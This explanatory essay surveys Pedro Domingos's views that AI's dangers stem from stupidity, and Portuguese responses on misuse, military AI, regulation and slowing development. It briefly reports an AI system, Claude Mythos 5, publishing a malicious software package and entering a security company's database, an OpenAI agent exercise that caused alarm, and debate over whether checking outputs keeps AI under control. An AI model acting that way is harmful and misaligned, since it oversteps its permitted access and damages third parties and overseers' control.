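Domingos's claim about stupidity is weakest on misuse. On *45 Graus* he said that the real dangers of AI all come from its being too stupid, but a few minutes later he counted criminals and totalitarian regimes among them. Smarter machines would fix misunderstanding, but they would tend to make misuse worse, because a fraudster is more dangerous with a clever AI than with a stupid one.

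He returned to the subject with Lusa, in the Notícias ao Minuto piece on disinformation, where he compared AI to a machine gun and wanted people to look past the AI to see who controls it. He played down the flood of false information because people can absorb only so much of it and AI already filters out most of what millions of people produce. He concluded that we need "more and better artificial intelligence".

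He is right about the filters, which no human staff could replace. But limited attention protects people only against the quantity of messages. Domingos says that AI's great economic role is to make intelligence cheaper, and cheaper intelligence lets a liar write a different message for each reader. His machine gun comparison is also awkward, because hardly anyone responds to the danger of machine guns by proposing more and better ones. Most countries agree that the danger lies with the person holding the gun, and they restrict who may have one for that reason.

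By January 2026, control had become his main theme. Speaking to Torrao, he defended the Pentagon's use of AI, but he also said that running Grok there risked mistakes and new security holes, and that the question was how reliable and safe such systems are. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had praised AI that operates without "ideological restrictions" on legitimate military uses. In the same article, the sociologist Vania Baldi asked whether those restrictions meant the constitution and human rights.

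Domingos thinks an AI minister should be an extension of the human minister. He pointed to investment funds where an AI "partner" votes on acquisitions but does not make the final decision. A ministry that uses AI should involve its own staff, civil society and the industries affected, and should treat the AI's output as an aid to memory that somebody has to verify. He also hopes for something like direct democracy, in which everyone has AI agents that negotiate and form alliances with other people's agents on their behalf.

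Domingos considers responsibility an easy question, since the owner answers for what an AI does. But if xAI's Grok makes a fatal mistake on a Pentagon network, xAI built the system and the Pentagon chose to use it, so his answer doesn't settle how to divide the blame. Holding either of them to account also requires law. Domingos could say that ordinary liability law is enough, but his demand that citizens get a share of control goes well beyond it. In his novel, the chief executive eventually agrees to share control voluntarily, but real owners may be harder to persuade.

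### How stupid is AI now?

Domingos gave all of this advice at a time when he thought AI was stupid in a particular way. On *45 Graus* he said that even the best algorithms from all five schools generalise only to cases close to those they have already seen. For example, he said Google had recorded millions of hours of driving, but 99.9% of it was much the same, and a self-driving car that met something truly new would do something absurd. He added that neural networks don't make scientific discoveries.

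They do now, at least in mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the field's most famous open problems, which had no published proofs to copy.

Domingos had himself described how something like this might happen. In his research, he tries to reach distant cases through many small steps. A red mug is still a mug if it is painted blue or made narrower, so a system that has learned both facts can recognise a narrow blue mug it has never seen. After hundreds of such changes, the result may look nothing like the original. A long proof is also a chain of small steps, and the system can use a proof checker to find out when one of them is wrong. A car on an unfamiliar road has no such checker, so his premise may still hold for driving.

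AI has not become steadily safer as it has become more capable, as it should have if stupidity were the whole problem. Some mistakes have become rarer, but greater ability also made at least one accident possible. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database, which a chatbot from 2023 would hardly have managed.

Domingos has one more argument that greater ability needn't mean less control, which he made in the London Futurists interview but not on *45 Graus*. It answers the sub-goal objection. He accepted that an AI may develop sub-goals that people don't control, but said that they can keep checking its output for violations, because "solving AI problems is exponentially hard, but checking the solutions is easy". This is true of a mathematical proof, which a computer can verify line by line, but not of a loan decision, whose result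 takes years to appear and is never known for refused applicants, or of an agent that takes thousands of actions on other people's computers. Domingos also speculated that checking whether AI systems still follow their objective functions may one day be the full-time job of most people, which would be surprising if checking were easy.

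## How were his views received in Portugal?

Few people in Portugal have responded to Domingos in print. José Maria Pimentel challenged him in person on *45 Graus*. The only other direct responses found in web searches came from Domingos's old department and a blogger, and neither disputed his argument. Letters pages, books and the newspapers' own archives may contain others.

### Direct responses

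Pimentel introduced the 45 Graus episode as one of his densest in knowledge and ideas, and warned listeners that some of the ideas were controversial. His objections about dogs, lions and bank loans are the most thorough Portuguese-language criticism of Domingos found in the searches.

The department of electrical and computer engineering at Técnico, where Domingos had studied, quoted his *Visão* line about stupid computers in an item that was otherwise about a former student's success and machine learning in products such as Siri and Google Now. The department was evidently proud of him, but it didn't comment on whether he was right.

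Pacheco-Torgal, most likely the University of Minho civil engineer Fernando Pacheco-Torgal, wrote about the *Expresso* essay on a personal website and quoted its central claim without questioning it. His only complaint was that the essay's closing promise of personal assistants was old, since *The Economist* had made it on page 58 of a December issue. He added that he would gladly wait for his own assistants if AI could help the police catch online sadists who commission torture videos. Domingos had also linked AI to policing, comparing it to faster police cars.

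Pacheco-Torgal then recommended a different article, by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They describe generative AI as a cultural technology that reorganises human knowledge and passes it on with some noise. They want people to stop fearing that it will rise against them and to work out how to direct it for the good of the economy, bureaucracy and democratic politics. Domingos also thinks people should stop fearing an AI uprising, but the call to direct the technology is harder to reconcile with his views, because doing so through public institutions usually involves rules. Pacheco-Torgal didn't discuss this tension.

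### Alongside Vania Baldi

Vania Baldi, a sociologist and researcher at OberCom, a Portuguese communications observatory, appears with Domingos in the *Weekend* feature of January 2026. Both men were answering a journalist's questions about Albania's AI minister and the Pentagon's use of Grok. Baldi was not replying to Domingos, and nothing in the article suggests that either had seen the other's answers.

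Domingos and Baldi differ most over the Pentagon's use of AI. Domingos thought the Pentagon had to use it, but had doubts about its reliability and security. Baldi told Torrao that he was worried about a private system gaining access to sensitive public data, and about connecting AI to combat without giving a human the final decision. But he thought military AI could even help prevent war crimes if it incorporated principles such as sparing civilians and never using biological weapons. He thought a system built on any other ideology would be more dangerous.

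A more reliable Grok would not remove either of Baldi's worries, because its owner could still see the data and a perfectly reliable weapon would still carry out an unlawful order. Domingos could answer the second worry by applying to weapons the rule he described for investment funds, where the AI has a vote but not the final say. Torrão doesn't quote him saying whether he would.

Domingos and Baldi agree that a machine can't be held responsible. Domingos assigns responsibility to its owner. Baldi says that asking who is responsible demolishes any idealised picture of an algorithm in government as something that created itself and has no ties to its programmers. This draws attention to the programmers, whom Domingos's rule leaves out unless they also own the system.

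Domingos and Baldi are closest on what AI could do for democracy. Domingos believes it can "spectacularly" increase the transparency of politics and citizens' power to intervene. Baldi also sees advantages, provided the data represent the population's full diversity and any citizen can check the data, the algorithms and the path from input to output. He names Finland, the Netherlands and Barcelona as leaders in open systems for government, and likes projects in which associations and activists help design the AI and can correct it.

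A simple scoring formula, such as a bank's linear regression, could realistically meet Baldi's test. The test is much harder to meet for a large neural network, because publishing billions of connection strengths would not show a citizen why the network reached a decision. Domingos's alternative is for everyone's AI agents to negotiate with everyone else's, but a handful of companies would probably supply the agents, and citizens would have to trust them. Baldi distrusts big companies' projects because the companies manage them so opaquely. He thinks the result will always depend on the quality of a country's democracy, and that AI literacy should therefore be "democratic and political". Domingos also wants citizens to understand enough to demand control, but he talks more about understanding the technology than about reforming institutions.

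### Researchers with similar doubts

Many other people in Portugal have argued about the same questions, but none is known to have been responding to Domingos. Most are specialists, executives and columnists, so their views don't indicate what the Portuguese public thinks.

Some Portuguese researchers share his impatience. Vinagre and Moniz (2020), in *Inteligência Artificial*, complained that public debate about AI keeps starting from false or improbable premises, and partly blamed fiction and marketing. In an essay for a volume from the Lisbon arts centre Culturgest, André Martins did not find it plausible that the most imminent dangers of AI come from superintelligence. According to Mais Educativa's *A relação Homem vs. Máquina* (2024), Arlindo Oliveira, a professor at Técnico, argued in March 2024 that research is not moving abruptly towards machines controlling people.

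Martins and Oliveira make more modest claims than Domingos. A danger can be real without being imminent, and people could lose control gradually instead of abruptly. Either could hold his own view and still think Domingos's 0.001% estimate is far too low.

António Branco, who coordinated the first major generative AI model for Portuguese, has also criticized Europe's approach to AI, but he complains that Europe only regulates and doesn't invest enough in the technology, while Domingos thinks the regulation is itself a mistake. Branco told Lusa in a December 2023 interview that the United States will go on innovating, China copying and Europe regulating (Sul Informação, 2023). Someone could share Branco's view and still support the AI Act, as long as it came with public money for European models.

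### Neil Lawrence and the companies

Neil Lawrence, a British professor of machine learning at Cambridge and former director of machine learning at Amazon, has perhaps the most interesting mixture of agreement and disagreement with Domingos. In March 2025 he came to Lisbon to present the Portuguese translation of his book *The Atomic Human*. He told Diário de Notícias that digital technology was playing a large part in the erosion of democracy, and the newspaper took the headline of *A tecnologia digital está a desempenhar um grande papel* (2025) from that remark.

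A day later *Visão* published a longer interview with Lawrence, *Neil Lawrence, investigador de IA* (Teixeira, 2025). Teixeira asked him whether people were creating something more intelligent than themselves that might escape their control. Lawrence replied that they already had, with social networks. He said these are not more intelligent than we are, but hold so much information about us that in some ways they understand us better than we understand ourselves. His answer closely resembles the line about stupid computers that Domingos had given the same magazine about nine years earlier.

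Domingos and Lawrence draw opposite lessons from it. Domingos wants to make the computers smarter, while Lawrence blames what he calls the digital oligarchy, the large technology companies that built their power through ordinary digital systems before AI mattered much. On that view, a smarter feed controlled by the same company would not help, and could easily make the company stronger. Domingos, by contrast, told Lusa that European data law reflects too much worry about wicked companies.

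Lawrence also calls European regulation clumsy, and he thinks legislators treated being first as a matter of pride. But he accuses the companies of using fear of AI to distract attention from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. He objects to companies avoiding this law, so he presumably doesn't think that all regulation makes matters worse.

His accusation plausibly explains why a company might exaggerate existential risk, but not why Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google to talk about the risk, or why academics with no market to protect are also worried.

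### Two people who would slow down

Luís Moniz Pereira, an emeritus professor at NOVA University Lisbon and a pioneer of AI research in Portugal, signed the pause letter of March 2023 and explained why in a Portuguese interview. On *45 Graus*, Domingos had singled out two leaders of connectionism as the experts who had started to worry, but Pereira spent his career in logic programming, which makes him a symbolist in Domingos's scheme. His signature doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is, because the letter also warned about propaganda and the loss of jobs.

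Malo Bourgon disagrees with Domingos much more sharply. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Bourgon told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the institute is a non-profit dating from 2000. Luís (2026), in *Será difícil para Europa competir na fronteira da IA*, interviewed him for Lusa, and the agency split the interview into at least three pieces, as it had done with Domingos. According to its July 2026 headlines, Bourgon thinks that Europe will find it hard to compete at the frontier of AI, that governments could slow AI down if they intervened, and that nobody knows how to train an AI to guarantee human values.

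The last of these contradicts Domingos's main argument, that people keep control of a machine by choosing its objective function.

The claim about governments bears on Domingos's other argument, that a pause stops the police and lets the robbers drive on. Bourgon discussed several possible measures on the podcast Clearer Thinking, including chip tracking, limits on training, inspections, and an agreement between the United States and China. Training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could record where the chips go, require permission for any training run above a set amount of computation, and send inspectors to the data centres. Bad actors would then have trouble training such models.

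This is a better answer to Domingos than a voluntary six-month pause, but it also has weaknesses. Better algorithms need less computation to reach the same result, so a fixed threshold would let through increasingly capable models. It would not affect models that criminals can already download. The US and Chinese governments would also both have to want it.

Inês Lynce, another professor at Técnico, does not clearly belong in this camp. INESC-ID's *Inês Lynce on the evolution and current state of AI* (2026) quotes her as saying on a January 2026 podcast from the news site *ECO* that "we must stop and see, as a society, what we want from artificial intelligence". She was asking society to decide what it wants, which is different from asking laboratories to stop training models.

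### The argument of September 2026

The question of slowing down came back in September 2026. Cabrita-Mendes (2026), in *A IA ‘má’ chegou ao mundo muito mais depressa*, reported that the heads of the big AI companies had themselves called for more regulation and slower development, and that Donald Trump and China had refused for fear of losing ground to rivals. RTP traced the alarm to an exercise in which OpenAI gave missions to thousands of autonomous agents on a computer supposedly cut off from the internet.

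Pedro Santa Clara, the economist who founded the Portuguese branch of the programming school 42, was on *Grande Entrevista* that week. He called reports of a risk to humanity exaggerated and blamed widespread ignorance, much as Domingos blames fear of the dark. But he accepted some worries as legitimate, such as AI's effect on the economy.

He was also suspicious that so many people had become worried at once. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while spending vast sums on a race with each other, and that nothing would suit them better than to freeze things as they were. Rodrigo Adão da Fonseca had a similar suspicion. He wrote in the online newspaper *Observador* that a slowdown presented as ethical relieves the most immediate pressures without anyone having to admit to them (Adão da Fonseca (2026), in *É preciso desacelerar a IA?*).

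The suspicion is reasonable, but the companies' behaviour fits sincere fear just as well. A frightened company would also ask for rules that bind its competitors, because they could overtake it if it stopped alone. The worry was also less sudden than Santa Clara suggested, since the pause letter was more than three years old.

The economist Filipe Garcia opposed a slowdown for nearly the opposite reason. Garcia (2026) argues in *É inteligente abrandar a IA?* that if today's leaders slow down, whether for ethical reasons or for lack of money, they will simply give time and resources to those who don't. Santa Clara thinks the leaders would gain, but both can be right because they have different slowdowns in mind. Santa Clara's binds everybody, which protects the leaders' position and saves them money, while Garcia's is adopted by the leaders alone, which lets their rivals catch up. Domingos's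 example of robbers who ignore the pause fits Garcia's version.

On 3 October Lusa published an interview with the chief executive of DE-CIX, a company that runs internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another. Executive Digest's *Resposta não é abrandar IA mas torná-la mais segura* (2026) says the answer is to make AI safer instead of slowing it down. Domingos would agree about not slowing down, but he expects greater intelligence to make AI safer. A company that followed the DE-CIX advice might have to pay for safety work that doesn't make its models smarter.
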